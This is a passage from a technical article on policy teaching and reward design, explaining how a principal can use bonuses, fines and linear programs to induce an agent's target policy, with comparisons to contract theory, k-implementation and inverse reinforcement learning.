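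**Distance** counts lowering a reward the same as raising it. To get the child out of the park at the smallest distance, the designer cuts the reward for each step of staying by 0.38, adds 0.19 for leaving and adds 0.10 at Home. Most of the change falls on staying because the cut applies at every step the child stays, so a small cut has a large effect. With bonuses alone, the smallest distance would rise to 0.89. Allowing cuts leaves the child worse off. Its value from School falls from 2 to about 1.62, and the bonuses it collects are worth only 0.12.

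*Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact solution for the smallest change in rewards when actions do not affect what happens next. The designer raises the reward for the wanted action and lowers any other reward above a certain level to that level. Suppose an agent values three options at 3, 1 and 0, and the designer wants it to choose the last. Ignoring the margin needed to break ties, the designer raises the 0 to 1.5, lowers the 3 to 1.5 and leaves the 1 unchanged.

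Banihashem and colleagues suggest that distance can represent the extra incentives a principal provides, or how conspicuous an attacker's tampering is. The second reading is better. A principal who pays in money loses nothing by lowering a reward and pays more if the agent collects a bonus every day instead of once, but the distance does not account for either fact. The measure also suits an engineer who edits a learning machine's reward function and wants to stay close to the original, since no money changes hands.

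Other measures of the changes suit other purposes. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* treats the largest single change as the natural measure when the designer alters the rewards once, before the agent plans. For an agent that learns as it goes, the paper adds up the changes the agent encounters over time. Changes to the wanted actions keep adding to this total for as long as the agent takes those actions, while penalties on unwanted actions add less and less because the agent gradually stops triggering them.

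### Fines, and the option to leave

The lower bound depends on the assumption that incentives are never negative. If fines are allowed, the parent can get the child out of the park at no cost. Suppose the parent announces a fine of slightly more than 0.5 for every step the child stays after the first. Staying forever is then worth just under 4 − 2·0.5 = 3, while leaving at once is still worth 3, so the child leaves and the parent neither pays nor collects anything. If the fine also applied to the first step, the child would have to pay it once.

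The same method works for any target policy π. The principal threatens a large enough fine for every other action, and an agent that plans perfectly never incurs one. The agent still loses V*(start) − V^π(start). For example, the walk was worth 2 to the child before the threat and is worth 1.5 afterwards. With bonuses, the principal would bear this loss instead of the agent.

An agent that can walk away may refuse to bear it. Suppose the agent has an alternative worth W to it from the start. It will go along with the principal's scheme only if V^π(start) + Pay(π) is at least W, so

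Pay(π) ≥ W − V^π(start)

If the agent can turn down the whole scheme and keep its old rewards, W equals V*(start) and the original bound applies in full. If its only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, fines induce either walk at no cost to the parent. The parent could also charge the child up to 1.5 for permission to walk home through the park.

Contract theorists exclude such schemes by requiring every payment to be nonnegative, which they call limited liability. Dütting and colleagues justify this requirement because the two parties are in unequal positions and because it rules out "trivial but unrealistic solutions". They also give the agent a zero-cost action, which represents opting out. Under both assumptions, the agent can always get a payoff of at least zero, so the principal needs no separate condition to ensure that it participates. *Contracting with an Agent under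 Model Mismatch* does the same for sequences of choices by letting the agent terminate the contract at any step.

If the agent can leave partway through, that affects when the principal should pay. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints*, study a principal who chooses the actions and an agent who decides only whether to continue. The agent stops as soon as it expects to lose from that point on. On the road, the child expects −1 + ½·2 = 0, which is just enough to keep it walking. If being home were worth only 1 to the child, it would expect −0.5 and give up, however much the parent had paid it at the school gate, because past payments don't affect what it does next. The parent would have to move some of the payment to Home.

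Whether to allow fines depends on the principal's authority. Governments and parents can impose them, but a shop can't fine people for buying elsewhere, and a navigation app can't fine drivers for ignoring its advice. The lower bound applies when the agent is free to ignore the principal.

### Promises that cost nothing

A fine can be free because the agent never triggers it. The lower bound implies that a bonus cannot be free when a single agent has to give something up. With several agents, a bonus can be free, as in the example of the two machines.

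Monderer and Tennenholtz call the general problem k-implementation. The principal knows the game and promises each player a nonnegative payment for every combination of choices the players might make. It assumes only that no player uses a dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some other strategy and sometimes worse. The promises are a k-implementation of a set of outcomes if every combination of the remaining strategies leads to an outcome in that set and requires the principal to pay at most k in total.

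Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible k for inducing one particular outcome is the sum, over all players, of the most each player could gain by deviating while everyone else sticks to that outcome. With only one player, this sum is what that player loses by complying, which is the lower bound proved above.

In the machine example, the fast machine is worth 6 and the slow one 4, and each is worth half as much when shared. The cost of inducing an outcome depends heavily on which outcome is wanted.

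| Outcome wanted | What each user could gain by switching | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One user on each machine | Nothing | 0 |
| Both on the fast machine | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 |
| Both on the slow machine | 6 − 2 = 4 | 8 |

Inducing an outcome costs the principal nothing exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by deviating alone. The players might reach such an outcome without help, but they might also reach a different one or fail to coordinate. The principal removes this doubt by promising a large payment to any player who follows the plan when the others depart from it. Following the plan is then best whatever the others do, so everyone follows it and the principal pays nothing.

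When there is a second player, the principal can also break ties at no cost. *Game Implementation* (Chen, Haydn and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the principal pays one player 1 to match its best alternative and the other player 0.1 to settle a tie, for a total of 1.1. If the principal instead promises the 0.1 for a combination of actions that the first player will avoid, the tie is still settled and the total falls to 1. With a single agent there is no such combination, so the principal has to pay the extra amount.

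*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes how someone might use free promises to do harm. In some blockchain systems, users vote on whether a statement is true, and everyone who votes with the majority receives a reward P. A user who expects the others to vote honestly does best by voting honestly too. An attacker promises slightly more than P to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. Voting for the false answer now pays at least as much as voting honestly whatever the others do, and more if they vote honestly. So everyone votes for the false answer, they all receive P from the system, and the attacker owes nothing. Buterin credits the idea to Andrew Miller.

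The attacker's expected payment is zero, but voters have to believe the promise, so the attacker must lock up funds in advance or put a reputation at risk, and the amount at stake grows with the number of voters. Buterin discusses a defence in which voters put down a large deposit and lose it if they end up in the minority, which forces the attacker to promise more than the deposit. He also admits that Bitcoin's mining system is open to a similar attack and has survived anyway, perhaps because enough participants are altruistic to make attackers doubt they would succeed. Zhang and Parkes draw a related contrast with their own model, which caps every bonus so that the principal can't rely on unlimited promises.

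Inducing a behaviour with promises that cost nothing also depends on the principal knowing the players' preferences. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that when those preferences are private, the principal generally has to pay to induce even an equilibrium outcome.

The formula covers a single outcome. A principal who would accept any of several outcomes must first find the cheapest, which is much harder. Monderer and Tennenholtz offered a proof that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, but later researchers found an error in it. Chen and colleagues gave a correct proof, which holds even for two players and a budget of zero. They found that the main difficulty is choosing which acceptable strategy should dominate each strategy the principal wants to rule out.

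## When the expert's whole policy is known

A principal with an expert takes the expert's policy as the target instead of choosing among acceptable outcomes, and then only has to find the smallest incentives that induce the agent to follow it. This requires knowing the whole policy, which specifies an action for every state, including states the expert never enters. Suppose the older sister walks home by the road every day and says that if she ever found herself in the park, she would go straight home. The parents then know her whole policy, and they want the younger child to follow it.

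Parents who can pay for actions can use compensating payments, which induce any target policy at the lowest possible expected payment. Bonuses on states are harder to set because a bonus at Home rewards every route that leads there. Zhang and Parkes solve this version with a linear program, which minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns while keeping other weighted sums of them above or below given numbers.

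### The program line by line

The unknowns are the bonuses Δ(s). Let π be the target policy, T(s) the agent's total reward in state s, and D the most the principal can spend. Pay(s) is the discounted sum the principal expects to pay from state s onward if the agent follows π.

| Part of the program | Formula |
|---|---|
| Objective | Minimise Pay(start) |
| Total rewards | T(s) = R(s) + Δ(s) for every state |
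| Optimality with a margin | (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹T ≥ ε for every action a other than the target action |
| Expected payment | Pay(s) = Δ(s) + γ × (the expected Pay of the next state under π) |
| Spending limit | Pay(start) ≤ D |
| No punishments | Δ(s) ≥ 0 for every state |

The objective uses a single starting state. This loses no generality, because a dummy first state can send the agent to each real starting state with the right probability. The line for total rewards relates the agent's own rewards to the rewards it will act on, and the optimality line is Ng and Russell's condition with a margin added.

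The spending limit caps the same quantity that the objective minimises, so it doesn't change which bonuses are cheapest. The principal can find the minimum cost without the limit, then check whether it is within the budget.

The ban on punishments matters only because money is limited. With unlimited money, a principal could remove the fines from any mixture of bonuses and fines by adding a large enough amount to every state. Adding the same amount everywhere wouldn't change the agent's preferences.

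Every line of the program is linear because the policy is fixed, so the program only multiplies the unknown bonuses by known numbers and adds the results. If the policy were also unknown, the expected payment would multiply two unknowns, the chance of reaching a state and the bonus there. For example, a bonus of 2 at Home costs the parents 0.5 if the child walks home through the park and nothing if the child stays there.

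Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* traces this guarantee to Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, whose number of arithmetic steps also depends on how many digits the input numbers have. In November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm without that dependence. In any case, the linear program for policy teaching grows slowly with the number of states and actions. For example, an environment with 1,000 states and five actions has 1,000 unknown bonuses and 4,000 margin constraints.

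A variant of the program handles an agent that is wrong about where its actions lead. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, the principal pays for moves from one state to the next. The objective uses the true transition probabilities, which determine what the principal will pay, and the constraints use the agent's beliefs, which determine what the agent will do.

### The sister's policy as the target

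Only School and Park offer a choice, so the school example has just two margin constraints. Under the sister's policy, the road and the park both lead home on the next step. The choice at School therefore depends only on the total rewards on the Road and in the Park:

−1 + Δ(Road) ≥ 2 + Δ(Park) + ε

In the Park, going home has to beat staying:

1 + ½Δ(Home) ≥ 2 + Δ(Park) + ε

A bonus in the Park would make both constraints harder to satisfy, so the cheapest design has none. The parents offer 3 + ε on the Road and 2 + 2ε at Home. The child reaches the Road after one step and Home after two, so the expected payment is ½(3 + ε) + ¼(2 + 2ε) = 2 + ε. A limit of 2 is just enough if the child breaks ties in the parents' favour. With a margin of ε = 0.01, the parents need a limit of 2.01.

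A bonus of 4 on the Road alone also costs 2, but a child who ended up in the park would stay there, unlike the sister. Since the program covers the whole policy, it moves some of the money from the Road to Home.

Covering the whole policy adds almost nothing to the price here, but it can make a target impossible, as in the two-room example. The next section is about targets that leave the action open in some states.

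### Targets the principal cannot reach

If the parents can spend only 1, the program is infeasible, meaning that no set of bonuses satisfies all its constraints. The constraints themselves supply a proof. Adding half of the School constraint to half of the Park constraint gives

½Δ(Road) + ¼Δ(Home) ≥ 2 + ε + Δ(Park)

The left-hand side is what the parents expect to pay for bonuses on the Road and at Home, so no arrangement of bonuses can cost less than 2. Whenever a linear program is infeasible, some weighted sum of its constraints produces a contradiction like this. In the two-room example, adding the constraints for rooms A and B gives 0 ≥ 2ε, which is false for any positive margin ε. The budget doesn't appear in that contradiction, so increasing it wouldn't help.

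Contract theorists use the same reasoning when the principal sees results but not actions. Dütting and colleagues report a 1991 theorem by Hermalin and Katz that payments for results can induce an action unless some mixture of the agent's other actions produces the same results with the same probabilities at a lower average cost. If a mechanic's thorough and quick inspections lead to the same results equally often, no payment for results will induce the mechanic to do the thorough one.

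An infeasible program does not produce a next-best behaviour. With 1 to spend, the parents could easily pay for the park and then home, but the program can't identify this option because it doesn't include their own rewards G. The parents have to choose another target and run the program again.

That may take many attempts. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a teacher who would welcome any of several study methods but doesn't know the most effective one she can induce with a limited supply of gold stars. The teacher could instead accept any policy from a set, but this gives up the advantage of a fixed policy. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest change in rewards that makes an agent adopt a well-performing policy from an acceptable set.

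### Why the expert's policy can be the wrong target

Even parents who can afford to pay the younger child to follow the sister's policy may do better with another policy. The sister walks by the road unpaid, but the younger child must be compensated for giving up the park. If the parents measure the value of money and of the child's behaviour in the same units, they should subtract the expected payment from what each walk is worth to them.

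| Walk | Value to the parents | Expected payment | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the park | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Park, then home | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Road home | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Net of payments, copying the sister is no better than doing nothing. The parents do best with a walk that the sister never takes.

The effort example in Dütting and colleagues' survey can be adapted to show the same problem. Getting hard work costs the principal 2.5, and getting some effort costs 1. In the original example, the best result is worth 7 to the principal and the lesser result is worth 1. Hard work then brings in 6 on average and leaves 3.5 after payment, while some effort brings in 4 and leaves 3, so the principal should pay for hard work. If the best result were worth 5 instead, hard work would bring in about 4.33 and leave 1.83, while some effort would bring in 3 and leave 2. A principal who copied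 the most productive worker would then choose hard work and earn less than by paying for some effort.

Economists avoid the mistake by using Grossman and Hart's method, which solves one linear program for each action and chooses the action that leaves the most after payment. This works well with three actions but is impractical with a trillion policies, so choosing the best affordable policy needs other methods.

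There are still good reasons to copy an expert. The principal may have money it can't spend on anything else, in which case the road is the best walk that a budget of 2 can buy. Or the principal may not know how to write down G, and may trust the expert's judgement more than its own attempt at a reward function. Even then, it can use the price from the linear program to decide whether matching the expert is worth that much.

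### One incentive for several agents

Some incentives, like the layout of a website, are the same for everyone. In Dufton and Larson's model, the agents have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but each agent i has its own known rewards R_i. The agents do not affect one another. The principal wants a single Δ that makes every agent follow π.

Each agent has its own margin constraints, so with 1,000 agents there seem to be 1,000 times as many. Dufton and Larson show that most of them are redundant. If C_a stands for (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹, each agent's constraints are

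C_a Δ ≥ ε − C_a R_i

Only the right-hand side of the constraint varies between agents, because the left-hand side contains just the shared environment and bonuses. For each state and action, the principal can therefore keep the constraint with the largest right-hand side and drop the others, since bonuses that satisfy it satisfy them all. The resulting program has as many constraints as a program for one agent.

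Suppose a cousin comes to stay with the family. The cousin gets 1 per step from the park instead of 2, and loses 3 on the road instead of 1. Both children get 2 from being home. Ignoring the margin, the parents need these bonuses to induce the sister's policy:

| | Child alone | Cousin alone | Both, same bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on the Road | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Bonus at Home | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected payment per child | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

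The bonus on the Road depends on the cousin, and the bonus at Home depends on the child. If both get the same bonuses, the parents expect to pay 5 in total, compared with 4 if they could make each child a separate offer.

If π is strictly teachable to one agent when money is unlimited, it is teachable to any number of agents in this model. The principal can offer bonuses equal to a large multiple of any rewards that make π strictly best, so that the bonuses outweigh every agent's own preferences. So when the program for a group is infeasible for such a π, the cause is the limits on spending or on single bonuses.

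Dufton and Larson offer two responses. One is to teach as many agents as possible by testing subsets of the group, from largest to smallest, until the linear program has a solution. Each test is fast, but a group of 20 agents has about a million subsets, and a group of 40 has about a trillion. The bonuses still apply to the agents left out, and the method doesn't control how they respond.

The other option is to accept behaviour that resembles the target. Dufton and Larson propose scores for how similar two policies are in the short, medium or long term. A short-term score compares where each policy is likely to take the agent next from each state. A long-term score compares only where the agent ends up. Walking home through the park matches the sister's policy perfectly on the long-term score, so parents who could afford only 1 and cared only about the child getting home would have a solution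 within their budget. For a group of agents, the principal can add up the scores or try to raise the lowest one.

Maximising similarity exactly requires a much larger program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Dufton and Larson instead used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. They tested this search and the linear program on simulated grids where agents with randomly generated preferences had to take the shortest path to the centre. The linear program taught every agent the target, and its running time grew roughly linearly with the number of agents. Simulated annealing came within 0.01% of the best possible score. But they set the spending limit high enough to teach every agent exactly, so the tests show little about how well simulated annealing handles groups that cannot all learn the target, which is the case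 it is meant for.

### Incentives without envy

A principal who can make separate offers avoids the extra cost of a common incentive, but the agents may resent the differences. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* mentions tailored electricity tariffs for heavy users as an application, and these could annoy customers who already use little. In *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents* (2022), Gan, Majumdar and colleagues asked what it costs to prevent such resentment. One of their examples is a language class where a teacher gives students extra credits for working on their weakest skills. A student who already does this needs no credits, but may think it unfair that a classmate gets them for the same work.

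They define three standards of fairness, where an offer is the set of bonuses and penalties that one agent faces for its actions:

- Under weak envy-freeness, no agent would prefer another's offer if it had to follow the target policy.
- Under envy-freeness, no agent would prefer another's offer even if it could respond with any policy it liked.
- Under strong envy-freeness, all offers are identical.

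A teacher who can impose penalties can always meet even the strong standard by threatening everyone with the same large penalty for departing from the target.

Bonuses alone cannot always meet even the weak standard. Gan and colleagues prove this with two agents that have the same rewards but different discount factors, 0.9 for the patient agent and 0.5 for the impatient one. The target is to stay forever when at X and to leave for good when at Y, where leaving ends the process. Both agents would rather move back and forth between X and Y, which earns them 1 per move, so the teacher must pay each agent x per step for staying at X and a one-time y for leaving Y.

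The patient agent's y must be more than 9x + 1, because leaving Y means giving up the chance to return to X and collect x forever. The impatient agent's y must be less than 4x − 2, or that agent would go from X to Y to collect it. To prevent envy, the patient agent's x must be at least as large as the impatient agent's, and the impatient agent's y at least as large as the patient agent's. No nonnegative payments satisfy all four conditions, because payments stop when the process ends. If the teacher could keep paying agents after they left Y, the same large payment at every step for following the target would work for both. Gan and colleagues prove that bonuses are always enough when the discount factors are equal, since the teacher can then replace the later payments with a lump sum.

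All three standards add only linear constraints to the problem. Gan and colleagues measure cost by L2 distance, so finding the cheapest fair scheme is a convex program, which computers can also solve efficiently. If the teacher minimises the expected payment instead, the problem is a linear program again. In reward poisoning, an attacker tampers with a learning system's rewards to make it adopt a harmful policy. The attacker solves almost the same optimisation, though Gan and colleagues know of no case where an attacker would care about fairness.

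The price of fairness is the worst-case ratio of the cost of the cheapest fair scheme to the cost of the cheapest scheme with no fairness requirement. Gan and colleagues found how fast it grows with the number of agents n, the number of state-action pairs m, and λ, the largest value of 1/(1 − γ) among the agents, where γ is an agent's discount factor. If the largest discount factor is 0.5, λ is 2, and if it is 0.99, λ is 100.

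| Standard | Bonuses and penalties | Bonuses only, equal discount factors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak envy-freeness | λ√m | λn√m |
| Envy-freeness | λn√m | λ²n√m |
| Strong envy-freeness | λn√m | λ²n√m |

The school example shows the dependence on n. The sister takes the road without payment, while her brother needs an expected payment of 2. If the parents can only pay bonuses and want to avoid envy, they must pay the sister 2 as well, which doubles the cost. With ten children, only one of whom needed paying, the cost would rise tenfold. The size of the environment matters because a bonus that keeps one agent on target can tempt another away from it. The teacher then has to adjust rewards in many other states to correct this.

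Gan and colleagues conclude that fairness adds no significant burden. This is convincing for computation but less so for cost. With a discount factor of 0.99, λ² is 10,000, although few problems will come close to this worst case. L2 distance is also a poor guide to what a principal will spend. Gan and colleagues conjectured that similar bounds would hold for the total payment, but later found that the price may also depend on other factors, such as where the agents start.

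## When the expert is seen only through demonstrations

The principal usually has demonstrations from the expert rather than a whole policy. These are recorded runs that show the expert's action only in the states it visited. If the sister walks home by the road every day, her parents never see her in the park and can't tell whether she would leave at once or stay. If every move succeeds, watching her again doesn't help, because all her walks are the same. The forum post *Goal completion algorithm ideas* describes what an observer learns in such a case as a partial policy.

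### Leaving the unseen states free

The parents can require the sister's action wherever they saw her and accept any action elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues extended policy teaching to partial targets of this kind in 2009. If the parents pay for actions, accepting any action at the park lowers the posted budget from 3 to 2 but doesn't change the expected payment.

The parents still have to consider what the child would do in the park, since this determines how tempting the park is. If they assumed that the child would leave after one step, they would think the park was worth 1.5 to a child at School, and would promise 1.5 for taking the road. The child would turn this down, because staying in the park is worth 2.

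Banihashem and colleagues give a program that avoids this mistake. It has an unknown V(s) for every state, and it computes Q(s, a) from V in the usual way, with the new rewards included. There are two kinds of condition:

- In a state the expert visits, V(s) equals Q(s, a) for the expert's action, which must beat every other action by a margin.
- In any other state, V(s) is at least as high as Q(s, a) for every action.

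V may overstate the reward the agent can get off the expert's path. This does no harm, because the expert's action then has to beat an overestimate of the alternative's value. All the conditions are linear. Banihashem and colleagues use them to find the smallest change in rewards; a principal can instead use them to minimise the expected payment.

Leaving states free can also make an impossible target possible, as in the two-room example when the expert only ever stayed in room A.

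Partial targets are riskier when moves can fail. Suppose that anyone who sets out for the road drifts into the park one day in ten. The sister will sometimes end up in the park, but the parents have a 35% chance of not seeing this in ten walks. If they treat the park as free, the child will stay there whenever it drifts in. A promise of 1 for leaving the park would have raised the parents' value by 0.15 and the expected payment by only 0.05.

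### Working out what the expert's behaviour is good for

If the parents can't afford the road, a partial target gives them no alternative. To choose one, they need to know what makes the sister's walk better than the others. This is G, and they may not be able to write it down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving. Both can drive, but neither believes he could state exactly how a good driver trades off speed, distance from other cars and choice of lane.

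Their solution is to list what matters without saying how much. Each item on the list is a feature, such as being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car. Abbeel and Ng assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of features. A policy's feature expectations, μ, are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations:

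V = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + w_kμ_k

For the walk home, the features can be the Park, the Road and Home. The table gives each walk's discounted visits to these places and its value under three sets of weights. G is the parents' real objective, with weights of −1 for the Park, 0 for the Road and 4 for Home. G′ gives 1 for the Road and 0 for the other two. G″ gives 1 for the Park, 3 for the Road and 0 for Home.

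| Walk | Park | Road | Home | Value under G | Value under G′ | Value under G″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the park | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Park, then home | ½ | 0 | ¼ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Road home | 0 | ½ | ¼ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
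2. Find the weights, within a fixed total size, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, some mixture of the policies on the list comes very close to the expert's feature expectations. In the school example, suppose the algorithm starts with the policy of staying in the park. The weights that most favour the sister's walk are then in the proportions −1 for the Park, ½ for the Road and ¼ for Home. The best walk under these weights takes the road, so the algorithm has already found a match. But the weights are wrong, because the parents don't care about the Road for its own sake, and they care about Home four times as much as the Park.

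Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward. It doesn't need to, because two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under any reward weights, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations does as well as the expert. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including careful driving and trying to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm imitated all five. In the careful style, both the demonstrator and the learned driver spent about 60% of the time in the right-hand lane.

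The guarantee relies on the designer's control over the machine, which lets the designer get the expert's behaviour at no cost. A principal with a limited budget may have to settle for other behaviour, and then the choice of weights matters. The sister's walk is the best of the three walks under each of G, G′ and G″, so her demonstration can't distinguish between G, G′ and G″. It shows that her walk is at least as good as each alternative, but not how the alternatives compare with each other.

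Suppose the parents can spend 1, which is enough to pay for the park followed by home but not for the road. Under G, they should spend 0.5 on getting the child out of the park. Under G′, they would see no reason to, because both walks through the park are worth nothing. Parents who relied on G′ could keep their money and end up with −1 instead of 0.5. Under G″, they would prefer the child to stay.

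Demonstrations also don't reveal the scale of the objective. If G explains what the sister does, so does 10 times G. The scale doesn't matter to parents who want the best walk a fixed budget can buy, but parents can't tell from demonstrations alone whether a better walk is worth the extra money.

### Ranking the alternatives

The parents could close the road for a day. The sister would then have to go to the park, and if she went straight home from there, they would learn that she prefers going home to staying. That rules out G′, under which she would be indifferent, and G″, under which she would stay.

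Research on inverse reinforcement learning has studied this approach in general. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities can resolve the ambiguity. The result applies to experts whose choices are slightly random, because how often they choose each option shows how strongly they prefer it. A sister who always makes her best choice shows only which option is better. The paper also examines which changes to the environment would be most informative to an observer when changing the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration.

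The principal might also ask someone to compare two behaviours. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) found that comparisons narrow down the reward most when questions are unlimited, while demonstrations narrow it down more per question when only a few are possible. But this result is an average over everything an observer might want to know. Parents who can't afford the road want to know how the two walks through the park compare, so one question about those walks is more useful than another demonstration of the road.

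Without further information, the principal has to pick one of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose using the centroid, or average, of a set of these rewards. They aim to carry an expert's behaviour over to new environments or constraints, and a budget is one such constraint.

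A simple version works well in the school example. Suppose the Park, the Road and Home could each be worth anything from −1 to 1, with all combinations equally likely until the parents watch the sister. The combinations that fit her walk average about −0.45 for the Park, 0.29 for the Road and 0.05 for Home. Under these weights, the park followed by home is correctly ranked above staying in the park, at −0.21 compared with −0.45. Averaging works here because the sister avoided the park, and the park is unattractive under most explanations of her choice. The result is still a guess, and a principal who can close the road for a day should do that instead.

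Most of this work stops at finding a reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) combines an expert with reward design, but its designer starts with a complete target policy and changes the rewards round by round to help an agent that is still learning.

### Getting as close as the budget allows

The principal can also avoid choosing a single objective. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, look for the policy that compares best with the expert under the least favourable weights. They assume that the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. Bad features get a minus sign, so that every weight is zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. The problem is then

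maximise over policies π: the minimum over weights w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)]

This is a zero-sum game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the weights. The worst weights for a policy put everything on the feature where it does worst relative to the expert, so the best policy is the one with the largest margin over the expert on its worst feature. If every policy is available, this margin can't be negative, because copying the expert gives a margin of zero. It can be positive if some policy beats the expert on every feature.

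With a limited budget, the principal may be unable to induce the expert's policy, and the result may be negative. The size of a negative result is the most the principal can lose by inducing the affordable policy instead, whatever the true weights are.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) turns the game into a linear program. Its unknowns are the state-action frequencies x(s, a), where x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. All but the last line of this table come from that program, where φᵢ(s) is the amount of feature i in state s. The last line adds a spending limit D for a principal who pays for actions.

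| Part of the program | Formula |
|---|---|
| Objective | Maximise B |
| Worst comparison with the expert | B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s)x(s, a) − μᵢ(expert) for every feature i |
| Visits add up | Σₐ x(s, a) = (chance of starting in s) + γ × (discounted number of moves into s) |
| No negative visits | x(s, a) ≥ 0 |
| Spending limit | Σ R(s)x(s, a) ≥ V*(start) − D |

With compensating payments, inducing a policy π costs V*(start) − V^π(start). The agent's own value V^π(start) is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by its visit frequency. A limit on the payment is therefore a linear constraint on the visit frequencies, even though the policy is unknown.

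Suppose the parents know that time in the park is bad and being home is good, but not how much each matters. The sister spends no time in the park and has ¼ of a discounted visit to Home. Walking home through the park falls short of this by ½ on park time and matches it on being home. Staying in the park falls short by 1 on park time and ¼ on being home. Under the program's solution with a budget of 1, the child takes the road one day in three and walks home through the park on the other two. The average payment is ⅓·2 + ⅔·0.5 = 1, and the worst shortfall is ⅔·½ = ⅓.

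The child won't mix its walks like this on its own, and no reward can make it strictly prefer a mixture, but the parents can randomize the payments they offer. On one day in three, chosen at random, they announce a payment for taking the road, and on the other days they announce one for leaving the park. The child faces a definite offer each day, and the parents can add a small margin to make it strictly prefer the walk they want. Under G, this schedule is worth ⅔ to them on average, compared with 1 for the sister's walk and 0.5 for the best single walk they can afford.

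The schedule works only if the budget limits average spending. If the parents can't spend more than 1 on any one day, the road is ruled out. The principal must then find the best single policy within the limit, which is much harder to compute, as proved in the section on choosing incentives without an expert.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng suggested a program that directly limits how often the learner visits each state, but they expected exact solutions to be feasible only for small problems. Four years later, Syed and colleagues solved their own such program on a 256 by 256 grid in about ten minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. The two faster versions of Syed and Schapire's algorithm took 24 and 31 minutes.

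### Few or flawed demonstrations

A learner needs fewer demonstrations when the reward is described by features. Abbeel and Ng tested this on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions, where the reward depended only on the region. Each move had a 30% chance of sending the agent in a random direction. Their algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A learner that copied the expert's action in every square where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. The number of demonstrations that guarantees a good result grows with the number of features, not the number of squares.

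The features have to include what matters, though, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they inevitably miss some of what the expert cared about. Abbeel and Ng show that if a weighted sum of the features matches every state's reward to within some error, the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to that error. Suppose the parents like the road partly because a neighbour watches the children there. If the only features are the Park and Home, the program will underrate the road by however much the parents value the neighbour's watching.

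An algorithm that matches a bad expert's feature expectations reproduces the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire's method can avoid some of them because it is given information about which features are good. Syed and Schapire compared it with Abbeel and Ng's matching method in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced all three behaviors, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, hit no cars and stayed on the road. Their method produced the same safe driving without any demonstrations.

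If the signs of the features are enough to produce good driving, as in that last result, a principal may not need an expert. But the signs alone lead to cautious driving, because the method prepares for the worst possible weights. An expert shows which combination of features is achievable and worth aiming for. When the demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, the method also drove fast, but with 0.5 collisions per second instead of the demonstrator's 1.1. Whether that is better than cautious driving depends on how much speed is worth.

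The linear program does less well than the older algorithm when the expert is flawed. In another driving test, Syed and colleagues used a demonstrator who cared only about speed, and scored the results with randomly chosen weights. The demonstrator scored 8.25, the linear program 8.84 and the older algorithm 9.83. The order was the same with two other one-sided demonstrators. When several policies do equally well on the worst comparison, the program selects one without regard to the other features. A principal could correct this by running a second program that keeps the worst comparison at its best level and maximises the sum of all the comparisons.

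### Guidance that only rules actions out

Some guidance consists of prohibitions. For example, an adviser may not know a child's best route home but still be sure that the child shouldn't cross the railway line. Banihashem and colleagues call the resulting problem admissible policy teaching. Each state has a list of admissible actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes an admissible action in every state it visits. As with partial targets, its actions in states it never reaches don't matter.

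The designer chooses new rewards R̂ to replace the original rewards R, and tries to minimise

(L2 distance between R and R̂) − λ × (the agent's score under R)

The score is the agent's value multiplied by 1 − γ, and λ is the weight on performance relative to the size of the change. Every policy whose score under R̂ is within ε of the best must be acceptable, so an agent that is slightly suboptimal or breaks ties badly still obeys the prohibitions.

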